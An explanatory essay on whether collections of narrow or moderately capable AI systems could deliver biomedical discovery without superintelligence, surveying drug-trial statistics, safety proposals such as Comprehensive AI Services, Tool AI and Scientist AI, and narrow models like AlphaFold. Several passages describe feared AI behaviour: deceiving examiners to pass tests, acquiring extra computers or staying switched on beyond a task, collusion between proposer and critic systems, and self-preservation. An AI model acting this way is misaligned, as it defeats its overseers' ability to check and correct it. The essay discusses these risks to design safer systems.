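# Could many narrow or moderately capable AI systems, rather than one superintelligence, suffice for biomedical discovery?

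## The question, its terms and the argument in steps

Biomedical discovery means finding out what causes a disease and which drug, vaccine or other treatment will prevent or cure it. Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of this work, and people disagree about how much AI the rest needs. The heads of the companies that build the most advanced systems promise cures for cancer, and sometimes for all disease. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI could perhaps work out how to cure cancer. In Transformer's account, developers are racing to build self-improving models because they assume that a problem as hard as cancer requires superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans and large human organisations across nearly all mental work.

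Critics answer that existing kinds of AI, working with scientists and laboratories, could deliver most of the benefit. One such critic, the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky, argues in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives limit progress more than a lack of intelligence does. She works for the institute, which campaigns for caution about advanced AI. The dispute also extends beyond medicine. If the promise of cures is false, the industry is using it to justify a dangerous race, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, the journalist Demsas (2026) also questions whether anyone would want to live alongside an AI powerful enough to cure cancer.

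### Three grades of AI and three ways to arrange them

A narrow AI system is built for one task or family of tasks and has no ability outside it. The standard biomedical example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence but cannot read a paper or plan an experiment. In July 2021, DeepMind released predicted shapes for nearly every human protein. According to Transformer, AlphaFold worked so well because a huge, clean public collection of known structures already existed, the desired output was perfectly clear, and biologists already had ways to check the answers.

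A moderately capable AI is a general system at or below the level of a human expert, with limited ability to pursue goals on its own. One example is a language model that reads several hundred papers on a rare kidney disease and suggests existing drugs that might be worth trying.

No superintelligence exists yet. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes it as more capable than large organisations of humans. In medicine, that would mean a system that could out-think a whole drug company, from choosing the disease mechanism to designing the last trial. The report cautions that such a system would not be omnipotent, and it does not assume a cure for ageing.

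These categories have no sharp boundaries. A narrow system can be very capable at its one task, as AlphaFold is, predicting protein structures better than any person could. "Moderately capable" is harder to define because the skills of general systems are so uneven. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, and others that found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system, which no human expert does. A leading model of 2026 is therefore moderately capable at some tasks and well beyond that at others, and anyone who says that "today's AI" would be enough for medicine should say whether they include such a model.

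In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) sorts AI systems by how autonomous, general and intelligent they are. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or exceeds top human ability on all three, and he attributes the special danger to that combination. A system with only one or two of these properties can be very powerful and still be a tool.

Many limited systems can work on one disease in different ways. The simplest is a set of single-task tools. A biologist uses one model to predict a protein's shape and another to find molecules that might bind to it, and she decides what the results mean and what to do next.

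In a directed team, the systems are agents, meaning they pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as searching, running code or calling tools. An orchestrator, which can be an agent or just a program, divides the problem, assigns the parts and combines the results. Genewein and colleagues mention a biomedical case in which agents run tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs.

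A self-organising swarm has no orchestrator. Agents pick their own tasks, read each other's results and build on whatever looks promising, much as the scientists in a field do. People use the word "swarm" for both directed and self-organising groups, which obscures the fact that only a directed one has a plan that a scientist can read before the work starts. In either kind, the agents may all run on one base model, the general language model underneath, so the work of a thousand agents can amount to a thousand answers from the same model.

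### From a target to a Phase 3 trial

*From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials* (Cuffari, 2026) explains that the search for a drug usually begins with a target, such as a receptor, enzyme or signalling protein that plays a part in the disease. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation*, a review of computer methods for drug design, describes the next steps. When genetic or biochemical evidence suggests a candidate target, researchers have to confirm that it contributes to the disease and that changing its activity would help. Then they look for hits, which are molecules that bind to the target and disrupt its function. A hit is rarely good enough to be a drug, so chemists improve it in repeated rounds of designing, making, testing and analysing, until it binds tightly to the target, has little effect on other proteins and dissolves properly.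 In preclinical work, much of it in animals, researchers check for toxic effects before any person takes the drug.

*Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, a modelling study from 2019, estimates that about 4 in 100 preclinical programmes end in a licensed drug. Its figure for targets is lower, about 2 in 100, because several drugs often share one target. At that rate, a company would have to pursue 114 targets at once to have a 90% chance of at least one success, assuming the programmes succeed or fail independently of each other. The probability that all N programmes fail is then 0.98 to the power N, which first drops below 10% when N is 114. If better choice of targets doubled the success rate to 4 in 100, the company would need 57 targets.

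Trials in people have three phases. The sizes and lengths below come from *Step 3*, a public guide by the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The success rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which used records of 10,954 development programmes, each one a drug for a particular disease.

| Stage | Participants | Length of a study | Share that succeeds, 2014–23 |
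|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | several months | 47.3% |
| Phase 2: signs of benefit, side effects | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | 28.0% |
| Phase 3: test of benefit in a large group | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55.0% |
| Application to the regulator | none | not given | 91.8% |

The product of the four rates is 6.7%, the chance that a drug entering Phase 1 reaches the market. For cancer drugs it is 4.7%. Successive earlier editions of the same analysis put the overall figure at 10.4%, 9.6% and 7.9%. *Applications of artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (Dey and Amour, 2025) gives about 14%. The FDA guide has quite different rates for the separate phases (roughly 70%, 33% and 25 to 30%), but their product is also between 6 and 7%.

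The trials are also slow, and they have not been getting faster. An executive at IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, reports in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) that clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. The FDA's ranges add up to less than seven years, even at their upper ends. Waiting explains part of the gap. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and the pauses between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Dey and Amour put the whole path from target to approval at 10 to 17 years.

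The largest share of drugs fails in Phase 2, and the reason matters for the dispute about AI. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and whether the body handles it well, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the molecule's target helps patients with the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, reports that molecules from AI-based companies pass Phase 1 80 to 90% of the time but pass Phase 2 only about 40% of the time, close to the historical norm. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) finds the same pattern among small companies, with 75% of AI-enabled programmes passing Phase 1 and no advantage over similar companies in Phase 2.

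Both samples are small. The value of a Phase 1 pass is also in some doubt, because Chancellor notes that companies increasingly use Phase 1 to weed out drugs that look ineffective, and a company that does less of this will have a higher pass rate. The Phase 2 result is harder to explain away, and suggests that AI has so far become better at making molecules than at choosing their biological targets.

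A bottleneck is the step that limits the speed of a whole process, no matter how fast the other steps are. If AI reduced the time spent on all the laboratory stages to zero, a drug that entered trials tomorrow would still take about ten years, the current median. If AI instead doubled the Phase 2 success rate to 56% and changed nothing else, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 13.4%, but the drug would still take about ten years.

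### The capabilities that safety researchers fear

Some abilities worry safety researchers much more than others. A system that can work autonomously for days or weeks, with nobody checking its steps, can pursue a bad goal or plan for a long time before anyone notices. Deception makes other safeguards less reliable, because a system that misleads its examiners can pass their tests. Hacking would give a system or its user control of other people's computers. A system that automates AI research could help build more capable successors faster than people can examine them, and Aguirre expects a runaway in capability once AI matches human researchers in that field. Safety researchers also worry about help with weapons, which a system limited to biology could still provide because much of biology is dual use. The knowledge that helps to make a vaccine can also help to make a pathogen more dangerous.

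Tasks in medical research require these abilities to very different degrees. Predicting a protein's shape requires none of them, but a team of agents that runs a project for several months needs a fair amount of autonomy. Hacking skill is unwanted in a drug-discovery system, but a general model that writes good code will probably have some.

### What "suffice" could mean

People who say that limited AI would suffice may have any of four claims in mind.

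The most modest claim is that many narrow or moderately capable systems will produce some real discoveries. A few good examples would prove this. AlphaFold's structures are arguably one already, although Transformer could find no drug on the market that anyone had labelled as AI-discovered.

A stronger claim is that limited AI will speed up research, so that patients get treatments sooner or get more of them. Individual examples don't do much to support it, because development times and failure rates would have to fall, and across the industry they haven't. Roland sees an effect of AI on success rates at small companies but none on overall speed.

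One can also claim that limited systems would eventually achieve as much as a superintelligence would. Nobody can measure this because no superintelligence exists for comparison, so the case has to rest on arguments about what limits medical progress.

The most demanding claim is that many narrow or moderately capable systems would match a superintelligence equally soon. Transformer puts cancer deaths at more than 188,000 a week, which is nearly ten million a year. A five-year delay would be terrible even if the final result were the same.

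The claim that AI can speed up research is easily confused with the claim that a smarter AI would do better. Fortune (2025) reported the American energy secretary's hope that new government supercomputers could help turn most cancers into manageable conditions within five to eight years. Trey Ideker, who leads a cancer research programme, told the magazine that AI and big data could "absolutely" make a massive dent in that time, but that AI alone would not solve cancer. His prediction is about speed, and it is very little evidence about whether a smarter system would do better.

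A person can also give up the most demanding claim and still prefer limited AI. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, has a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her as saying she would wait a little longer for a cure if that let people approach the new technology more carefully. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, a forum post that calls for a shift to powerful narrow AI, likewise describes its goal in the title as an amazing future rather than the best possible one. People who hold this view need to show that the medical loss is smaller than the danger avoided.

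### The argument as five premises

The case for limited systems can go like this:

1. Scientists can divide biomedical research into bounded tasks, each within reach of a narrow or moderately capable system.
2. People or orchestrators can coordinate the parts, so that separate results add up to a finding.
3. Scientists can find out, at a bearable cost, which results to trust.
4. Greater intelligence would add little to what such a collection achieves.
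5. The collection is less dangerous than a superintelligence.

If all five steps hold, society can get most of the medical benefit and avoid most of the danger. But each step can fail separately, and the consequences depend on which one fails.

The larger claims for limited systems depend on decomposition, the splitting of a problem into smaller tasks that can be done separately and then combined. Decomposition suits protein structures very well. Transformer gives the spread of tumours as a harder case. Before any cell leaves, the tumour sends out proteins that prepare distant organs to receive tumour cells, and a perfect list of protein structures would not explain why. If understanding this takes one mind that considers molecules, cells and organs together, limited systems will still help with peripheral tasks and produce some discoveries, but the larger claims will be wrong.

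If the separate systems are hard to coordinate, their results accumulate and nobody combines them. Drug companies already have this problem with their human teams. The article in Applied Clinical Trials attributes it to slow handoffs and late decisions between trials, and its author thinks AI may be most valuable for coordinating the work. His company sells such services, so his view deserves somewhat less weight. If machines don't do the coordinating, scientists have to combine the results themselves, and research moves at their pace.

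A failure of trust would be worse in one respect, because more output would then do harm. Verification means finding out whether a claim is true, by calculation, laboratory experiment or clinical trial. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and about 93 in 100 drugs that enter them already fail. Many plausible but wrong candidates would lengthen the queue for laboratories and patients. Asking more agents to judge the candidates may not help, because agents built on the same base model are prone to correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

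If greater intelligence would add a lot, limited AI could still make discoveries and speed up research, but more people would die without superintelligence. Critics of the industry don't all agree on how much greater intelligence would add. In *F Cancer*, Marcus agrees with Javorsky that drug development needs systemic change, and he says beating cancer will also take deeper forms of AI that reason better about chemistry, physics and biology. Such AI would have to go beyond today's models, though it need not be superintelligent.

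If the collection is as dangerous as a superintelligence, the argument loses its purpose, even if the medical research succeeds. A single narrow tool might help someone build a weapon, or the many limited systems might together become a single powerful system. Genewein and colleagues count large collectives of agents among four possible paths to superintelligence. Two of the premises are therefore in tension, because the better the systems coordinate, the harder it is to call them a collection of limited systems.

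## What has been proposed in place of a superintelligence

People who want the benefits of advanced AI without a superintelligence disagree about what makes an AI dangerous, so they propose different limits. Some would accept superhuman ability as long as the system never acts on its own. Others would restrict each system to one subject, or cap the computing power that anyone may use. The choice of limit determines how much of a medical project is left to people.

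### Services with bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to the usual picture of a superintelligence as a single mind that plans and acts to get what it wants. He looked instead at how companies make AI systems and what people use them for. A company develops a system to perform a task for someone, and Drexler called such a system a service. As companies add services, the collection covers more of what people want done, including developing new services. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services. Together, the services could be superintelligent, even though no program among them rewrites itself or has goals of its own.

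One of his examples is translation. A translation program needs broad knowledge of the world, and it might one day translate better than any person, but it only turns text in one language into text in another. So a system can have very broad knowledge and still do a narrow job.

The safety of the arrangement depends on the bounds of each job. A drug researcher might ask a service to rank 10,000 molecules by how tightly they should bind to a receptor, and allow it one computer for one day. Acquiring a second computer or staying switched on after the day ends would not help the program meet that goal. An agent with the open-ended goal of curing a disease would have a reason to do both, since more computers and more time help with almost any large goal. Drexler sees strong optimisation as a safeguard. If the score includes a penalty for using resources and for side effects outside the task,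 a better optimiser will use fewer resources and cause fewer side effects. But this works only if developers manage to include the important side effects in the score, which is easy for computing time and much harder for effects such as misleading a tired scientist.

Drexler treats an agent as one more product that developers can offer where a task needs it. Large plans don't require an agent, since several systems can propose competing designs while others look for flaws, and a person then picks a design. If the critics keep no memory of earlier rounds, collusion with the proposers will be hard to develop.

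Drexler's model suits drug discovery well, because biologists and chemists already hand one another fairly well-defined jobs. It also offers medicine a great deal, since he sets no limit on how good a service may become. But it places few restrictions on what people build. Drexler argues that general agents offer no compelling value, which is a reason not to build them but won't stop anyone who wants to. He also warns that the services could help people build dangerous agents or do harm directly.

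After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler thought his model still described the world quite well, though he had expected many specialised systems rather than a general one that translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. Developers now give a general system a focused role through extra training or just instructions. An agent whose role is to check molecules for toxicity may therefore run on a base model that can do many unrelated tasks, in which case it isn't narrow AI even though its job is narrow.

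Drexler did not find this reassuring, because a model that can act as a toxicity checker can also be prompted to act as a schemer. He had argued in 2019 that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, but language models considerably weakened that argument. He now expects people to build general agents, although he still sees no good reason to prefer them.

### Tool AI

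Aguirre proposes allowing AI systems that have one or two of his three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence), which he calls Tool AI, and prohibiting systems that have all three. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he warns that combining even two properties brings higher risk and will take major efforts to manage. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can certainly hurt people, and contrasts it with a pet tiger.

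In this scheme, AlphaFold has high intelligence but neither generality nor autonomy. A self-driving car needs considerable skill and has more autonomy, since it steers and brakes without human approval. It still has almost no generality, so a faulty car can kill its passengers but can't take on unrelated tasks such as chemistry.

Current AI agents are much harder to classify. In early 2025, Aguirre thought that OpenAI's o3 model, with tools and supporting software, was possibly at expert level in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences, with limited autonomy. The leading systems of 2026 have gone further on at least two of the three properties, as their work in mathematics and computer security shows. An agent of that kind, running a drug project for weeks with access to a laboratory, would have the forbidden combination of properties or come close to it. Supporters of Tool AI therefore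 can't assume that every AI system now on sale would remain available to medicine.

Aguirre would enforce the boundary with hard caps on computing power, both for training a model and for running it. Training the large models of the GPT-4 era took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 arithmetic operations, and running one at the speed of human reading and writing takes very roughly 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. The training cap would limit how capable a model can become, and the operating cap would limit its speed, because a model that works a thousand times faster than its supervisors is difficult to supervise. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps through the few companies that make the specialised chips, partly with security features in the chips themselves.

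He would add strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so their developers would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from this liability. Regulators would also demand more of dangerous systems than of specialised ones, and would require guarantees of safety before anyone builds the most capable systems. AlphaFold and similar scientific models use far less computing power than the caps would allow, so biologists could keep using them.

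Tool AI also allows people to combine many components into one system. The whole could be both highly general and highly capable, even though no component would be close to AGI. Aguirre would therefore limit the system's autonomy with two conditions. People must make the key decisions, and where the system does act alone, its makers must quantify the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify the figure. For a biology system, the makers might have to show that the chance of its ordering a DNA sequence without approval is below one in a million. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs mathematically, but a language model with billions of internal numbers is very different from a short program. Aguirre calls the plan very ambitious.

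Aguirre accepts that cures will take longer without AGI, and calls this a real drawback. He argues that the millions of existing human experts would do far more with better tools, and that a cure is worth little if AI-driven instability has led to war or social collapse. Keep The Future Human adds that if humanity waits until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still get the benefits. But only people who live long enough would get them. At the present rate, nearly 100 million people would die of cancer during a ten-year wait, and some of them might have lived if cures had come sooner. Aguirre can reply that a catastrophe could kill everyone, but then the case for waiting depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much sooner AGI would bring the cures.

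### Narrow AI without AGI

In *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, Karl von Wendt argues that developers should not build a self-improving AGI unless someone proves that it shares human values, which he thinks nobody will ever be able to do. He says they should work on powerful narrow systems instead, which he expects to deliver cures for most diseases and many other benefits.

Von Wendt considers narrow AI safer because its knowledge is limited. AlphaFold doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so it can't represent the possibility of being switched off. On his account, self-preservation and the pursuit of power are side effects of general intelligence. Drexler instead attributes them to goals without limits in time and scope, and would expect even a very knowledgeable system to be safe if its task is small enough. The two views lead to different designs for medicine.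 A language model that has read all of biology and answers one question at a time is acceptable to Drexler, while von Wendt would want to know how general the underlying model is.

Von Wendt admits that even a large network of narrow systems would be no match for a self-improving AGI, and that developing all the separate systems might be harder and more expensive. He claims only that the result would be much better than either the present world or a catastrophe. He also acknowledges that interacting narrow systems could end up resembling an AGI, and would forbid any set of systems that combines awareness of its own situation with the ability to plan and act strategically. But he gives no test for when a set of systems meets that description, so a laboratory that connects forty narrow models to a planner couldn't tell whether it had broken the rule.

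### Societies of specialists

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) object to giant general models mainly because of their cost, energy use and shallow reasoning. They propose domain-specific superintelligences, small language models that outperform people in one field. A "society" of these models would cover many fields.

Each specialist would learn from a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link states a relation between two things. One link might state that a drug inhibits an enzyme, and another might state that the enzyme promotes scarring. Together they form a two-step path from the drug to the scarring. Training starts with a good collection of texts and a small example graph. A program called GraphMERT extracts more links from the texts and records the passage that supports each one. Software then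 follows paths through the graph and turns them into questions with worked reasoning, which are used to train the language model. In a later stage, the model receives a reward when its reasoning passes through the right links.

An orchestrator would send a question that spans several fields to several specialist models. Belova and colleagues give the example of diabetic kidney disease, which might need separate models for diabetes, kidneys, the heart, drugs and clinical guidelines. The order matters, because the drug model can't check a dose until another model has assessed the kidneys. The specialists could question one another, and a final stage would compare their answers with guidelines and known drug conflicts and pass uncertain cases to a human expert. A hospital could cover a rare disease by adding another specialist, without retraining the rest.

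The Princeton researchers report that individual medical models outperformed larger general ones. One has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and was trained on more than 24,000 reasoning tasks from a medical graph. It did significantly better than larger general models on a test of 3,675 questions in 15 areas of medicine. Another has 14 billion parameters and was trained only on paths of one to three steps, but it could also answer questions that needed four or five. It beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both far larger, on the hardest questions.

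These results support the claim that a small model can learn to reason well about medicine, but they don't show that a society of such models works. Belova and colleagues have a design for the orchestrator, the consultations between specialists and the final check, and they rely on results from other groups' systems to support it. They name integration and coordination overhead as the plan's main risks.

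The step from answering questions to discovery is also large. A model can do very well on paths through a graph because the graph already contains every link it needs, whereas the cause of a poorly understood disease may be a link that nobody has found. In one of the plan's own examples, a drug may treat a disease because it acts on a protein that the body makes more of in that disease. But the extra protein might be a harmless result of the disease or even part of the body's defence against it, and then blocking it would do nothing or make patients worse. Belova and colleagues class AlphaFold as a domain-specific superintelligence, but concede that this kind of success largely depends on a precise task and a way to check the answers, and many fields have neither.

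Under the plan, the specialists are meant to recommend, not decide, and a human must approve before anyone gives a patient a drug or takes another irreversible physical step. But the plan also includes an "AI Scientist" that forms hypotheses, runs experiments and learns from the results without human intervention. How much autonomy the AI has in a medical laboratory would depend on who sets it up.

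### Scientist AI, STEM AI and humanist superintelligence

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks agency should be removed from AI systems. In February 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. The system would give its answers as probabilities, so that users could see how uncertain each answer was.

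Suppose there are two theories of a lung disease. The first, with a probability of 60%, is that an overactive enzyme causes the scarring, in which case a drug that blocks the enzyme has a 50% chance of helping. The second, with a probability of 40%, is that the enzyme is a by-product, in which case the drug has only a 5% chance of helping. Scientist AI would weight each chance by the probability of its theory and estimate 32% (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05). A system that used only the more probable theory would estimate 50%. Scientist AI could also identify the experiment that would best distinguish between the two theories, and scientists would decide whether to run it.

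Bengio and his colleagues set no limit on how well Scientist AI may understand biology. If it worked, it could be superhuman at science, and its success would show that medicine can do without a superintelligent agent, but not that moderately capable AI is enough. In 2025 it was a research plan with no full working version. It would also be fairly easy to turn such a system into an agent, because anyone could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and have another program carry out the answers.

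Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a more unusual restriction in a 2020 survey of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. In his STEM AI proposal, developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings to make sure that it wasn't modeling anything else, especially people. It would be very hard for a system with no model of what people believe or want to deceive or manipulate them. Developers could still make the system as capable as possible within its subjects.

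Some of medicine fits this restriction, since protein structures and chemical reactions contain no information about human motives. Much of the rest doesn't, because doctors' notes, patients' accounts of their symptoms and scientific papers contain a lot of information about people. The language models behind today's agents learned from enormous amounts of human writing and are close to the opposite of STEM AI. Following Hubinger's proposal in biology would require training new models from scratch on molecular and laboratory data.

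Microsoft still calls its alternative superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced in November 2025 that the company would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and isn't highly autonomous. One of its first aims was a medical superintelligence that would perform at expert level across the full range of diagnosis and be strong at planning and prediction in clinics. These limits are part of the company's description of its own aims, so they are much less binding than a legal cap on computing power.

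Microsoft already had some evidence for the diagnostic part. In June 2025 its researchers reported on an orchestrator that makes a language model play a panel of doctors, who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its best version reached the right diagnosis about 85% of the time, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI, so the gap is weak evidence of how they would compare in normal practice. Every case also had a known diagnosis, so the study did not test whether the system could find a treatment that doesn't exist yet.

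### A new treatment for a rare lung disease

The table compares the proposals by applying each one's rules to the same request, which is to find a new treatment for a rare disease that scars the lungs and show that it works.

| Proposal | Main limit | Work for the AI | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | Scope, time and resources of each task | Separate services suggest targets, design molecules, and draft and criticise trial plans | Set the goal and the bounds, choose between plans |
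| Tool AI | The three properties together; computing power | Tools analyse patient data and propose targets and molecules | Make every key decision, from the target to the trial |
| Narrow AI without AGI | Breadth | Single-task models predict structures, binding and side effects | Pose each problem, combine the results, run the project |
| Society of specialists | Breadth of each model | Models for lungs, genetics and drugs answer the orchestrator's questions | Approve irreversible steps, provide missing laboratory data |
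| Scientist AI | Autonomy | Weighs theories of the disease and ranks experiments | Choose and carry out the experiments |
| STEM AI | Subject matter, with nothing about people | Solves the molecular and chemical problems | Handle everything that involves patients |
| Humanist superintelligence | Autonomy and field of use | Diagnoses patients and predicts how they will respond | Set research goals, test new treatments |

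Only Aguirre would put a general ceiling on capability, by capping computing power. Von Wendt rules out AGI but would let narrow systems become as good as they can. The other proposals allow at least some of the AI to be far better than any human expert at its work. Most of these people are therefore claiming that medicine doesn't need a system that is superhuman, general and free to act all at once, not that moderately capable AI would suffice.

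The proposals differ most in how the target is chosen. Under von Wendt's proposal, a biologist would have to form her own view of what causes the scarring with the help of separate predictions, and could easily miss a connection between two fields. The society of specialists might find that connection, but only if someone has already recorded the links. Scientist AI is the only proposal designed mainly for the case where nobody knows the cause, since it is built solely to compare explanations, but it is also among the least developed.

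If people have to approve each experiment, they can become the bottleneck. A system that suggests 200 experiments a week is of limited use to a group that can read and discuss only ten. Drexler thinks that people can guide and monitor fast research from outside its inner loop. In the lung project, people might approve a budget and a list of permitted experiments once a month and let the services work within those limits. Drexler makes this argument for basic research on technology and treats applications in the outside world as a separate problem. Monthly approval would be reasonable for cell cultures in a secure laboratory, but not for a trial in patients.

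Physical work would also slow the project down under all of these proposals. AI can already run some laboratory equipment, but Belova and colleagues rate this as demonstrated in a laboratory or similar setting, not yet in real-world operation. Technicians would still do much of the work with cells and animals. After that, doctors would have to find patients, get their consent, treat them and wait for results. For a rare lung disease, they might have to recruit in several countries to fill a Phase 3 trial.

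## What single-task models can do in biology

Most of these proposals would have narrow models do much of the scientific work, and AlphaFold is the usual example of such a model. It largely solved protein structure prediction, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. How far other narrow models can repeat that success depends on why AlphaFold worked.

### From a sequence to a structure

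A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape determines what the protein can stick to. Reading the order of the amino acids is cheap. Finding the shape used to be so slow that, according to Transformer, a doctoral student could spend most of their twenties preparing a handful of proteins for imaging.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans, Pritzel and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that made AlphaFold famous. The program first searches databases for similar proteins in other species, because the differences between them give clues about which parts touch. Suppose position 20 in the chain usually has a positive charge and position 85 a negative one, but in some species both charges are reversed. The two positions are probably neighbours in the folded protein, since changing only one would have broken the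 attraction between them. Many such pairs show up across thousands of related sequences.

AlphaFold's network keeps one table for the related sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions, and passes information between the two through 48 blocks of layers. The pair entries have to fit together in three dimensions (if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C), so the network updates each one using triangles of positions. Another part then converts the tables into coordinates, moving and turning each amino acid as a small rigid piece. The result goes through the network again several times, and AlphaFold gives every position a confidence score from 0 to 100.

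AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists had been filling since 1971. The output was well defined, since each atom has a position in space. Biologists also had a good way to check predictions, a contest called CASP. Every two years, its organisers collect newly solved structures before anyone publishes them and ask research groups to predict the shapes. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4 out of 100, and a prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as a structure determined by experiment.

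In 2022, DeepMind expanded its public database to more than 200 million protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, though some are more useful than others. For human proteins, AlphaFold was confident about only 58% of amino acid positions, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape.

### Binders, toxicity, cells and tumours

AlphaFold had a large, clean dataset, a defined output and an existing way to check that output. Binder design has nearly the same advantages. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, for example to block a receptor. The Protein Data Bank supplies the training data, the output is a sequence of amino acids, and a laboratory can make the protein and measure whether it binds. Reis-Filho and Chang, who write about AI and medicine, argue that scaling up models worked here first because biologists had already built the archive and the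 tests.

BindCraft, one of the best-known programs for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, more or less runs AlphaFold backwards. It starts with a random sequence, uses AlphaFold to predict how a protein with that sequence would sit against the target, calculates which changes would improve the fit, and repeats. A second network then rewrites the parts of the protein that don't touch the target, to make it more stable and soluble.

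The table gives results that four groups reported for their own programs. RFdiffusion comes from the University of Washington, AlphaProteo from Google DeepMind, BindCraft from a mainly Swiss academic team, and Chai-2 from the company Chai Discovery.

| Program | Targets tested | Share of designs that bound in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion (2023) | 5 | 19% overall |
| AlphaProteo (2024) | 8 | 9 to 88% on seven targets, none on the eighth |
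| BindCraft (2025) | 12 | 10 to 100%, with an average of 46% |
| Chai-2 (2025), antibodies only | 52 | 16% overall, at least one success for half the targets |

With earlier methods, far fewer than 1 in 100 designs typically worked, and laboratories had to test thousands. The four results aren't directly comparable, because the groups chose different targets and counted success differently. But a laboratory that has to make twenty proteins instead of twenty thousand can take on many more projects, including harmful ones.

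In *AI After Drug Development*, the machine-learning scientist Abhishaike Mahajan calls BindCraft transformative for targets that biologists have already studied well. He is less sure about proteins that have no fixed shape or that nobody has characterised. He also accepts that BindCraft shortens existing work rather than making something entirely new possible. A binder designed with BindCraft is still far from being a drug, because it has to survive in the body and reach the right tissue, and blocking the target has to help the patient.

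Toxicity is harder to predict. In 2014, American government agencies ran a contest called Tox21, in which researchers predicted how about 12,000 chemicals would behave in 12 laboratory tests. In *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery*, Ebner, Bartmann, Topf and colleagues (2025) went back to the original contest data. They found that the winning program and another from 2017 were still among the best, and couldn't tell whether the field had made substantial progress in a decade.

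Each Tox21 test has a clear output, such as whether a chemical activates a receptor. But a drug company wants to know whether a pill will damage someone's liver after six months, perhaps in combination with three other pills. Much of the relevant data is in companies' files on failed drugs, and the final check is a trial in people. Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It* cites an estimate by Alex Devereson of McKinsey that unintended effects elsewhere in the body cause about a quarter of mid- and late-stage failures. Current models struggle to predict these effects. According to IntuitionLabs, Schrödinger, known for computational drug design, halted one of its drugs in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.

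Cell-response models, often called virtual cells, predict how the activity of thousands of genes changes when a scientist switches one gene on or off or adds a drug. The task seems to meet all three conditions, since the datasets are enormous, the output is a list of numbers, and any properly equipped laboratory can run the experiment. But the results have been much worse than those for predicting protein structures.

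*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models on data from leukaemia cells in which scientists had activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the remaining 62 pairs. None of them did better than simply adding the two genes' separate effects, although five had already trained on very large collections of cells. For example, if activating gene A raises a third gene's expression by two units and activating gene B raises it by one, the addition rule predicts that activating both will raise it by three.

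More data may help. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its State model on more than 100 million cells that scientists had altered in some way, and reported in 2025 that the model beat simple baselines. But however large the dataset, a model never sees the same cell before and after a treatment because, as Transformer points out, measuring what is in a cell kills it. Most of the cells also come from a limited number of cell lines grown in dishes. The 100 million measurements are therefore a less complete record of how cells respond than 170,000 structures are of how proteins fold.

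Metastasis, the spread of a tumour to other organs, meets none of the conditions. Transformer notes that there is no "Cancer Data Bank". It is also unclear whether a model should produce a gene, a signal between organs, a drug or the right moment to give it. Checking a proposed explanation means following animals or patients while tumours grow.

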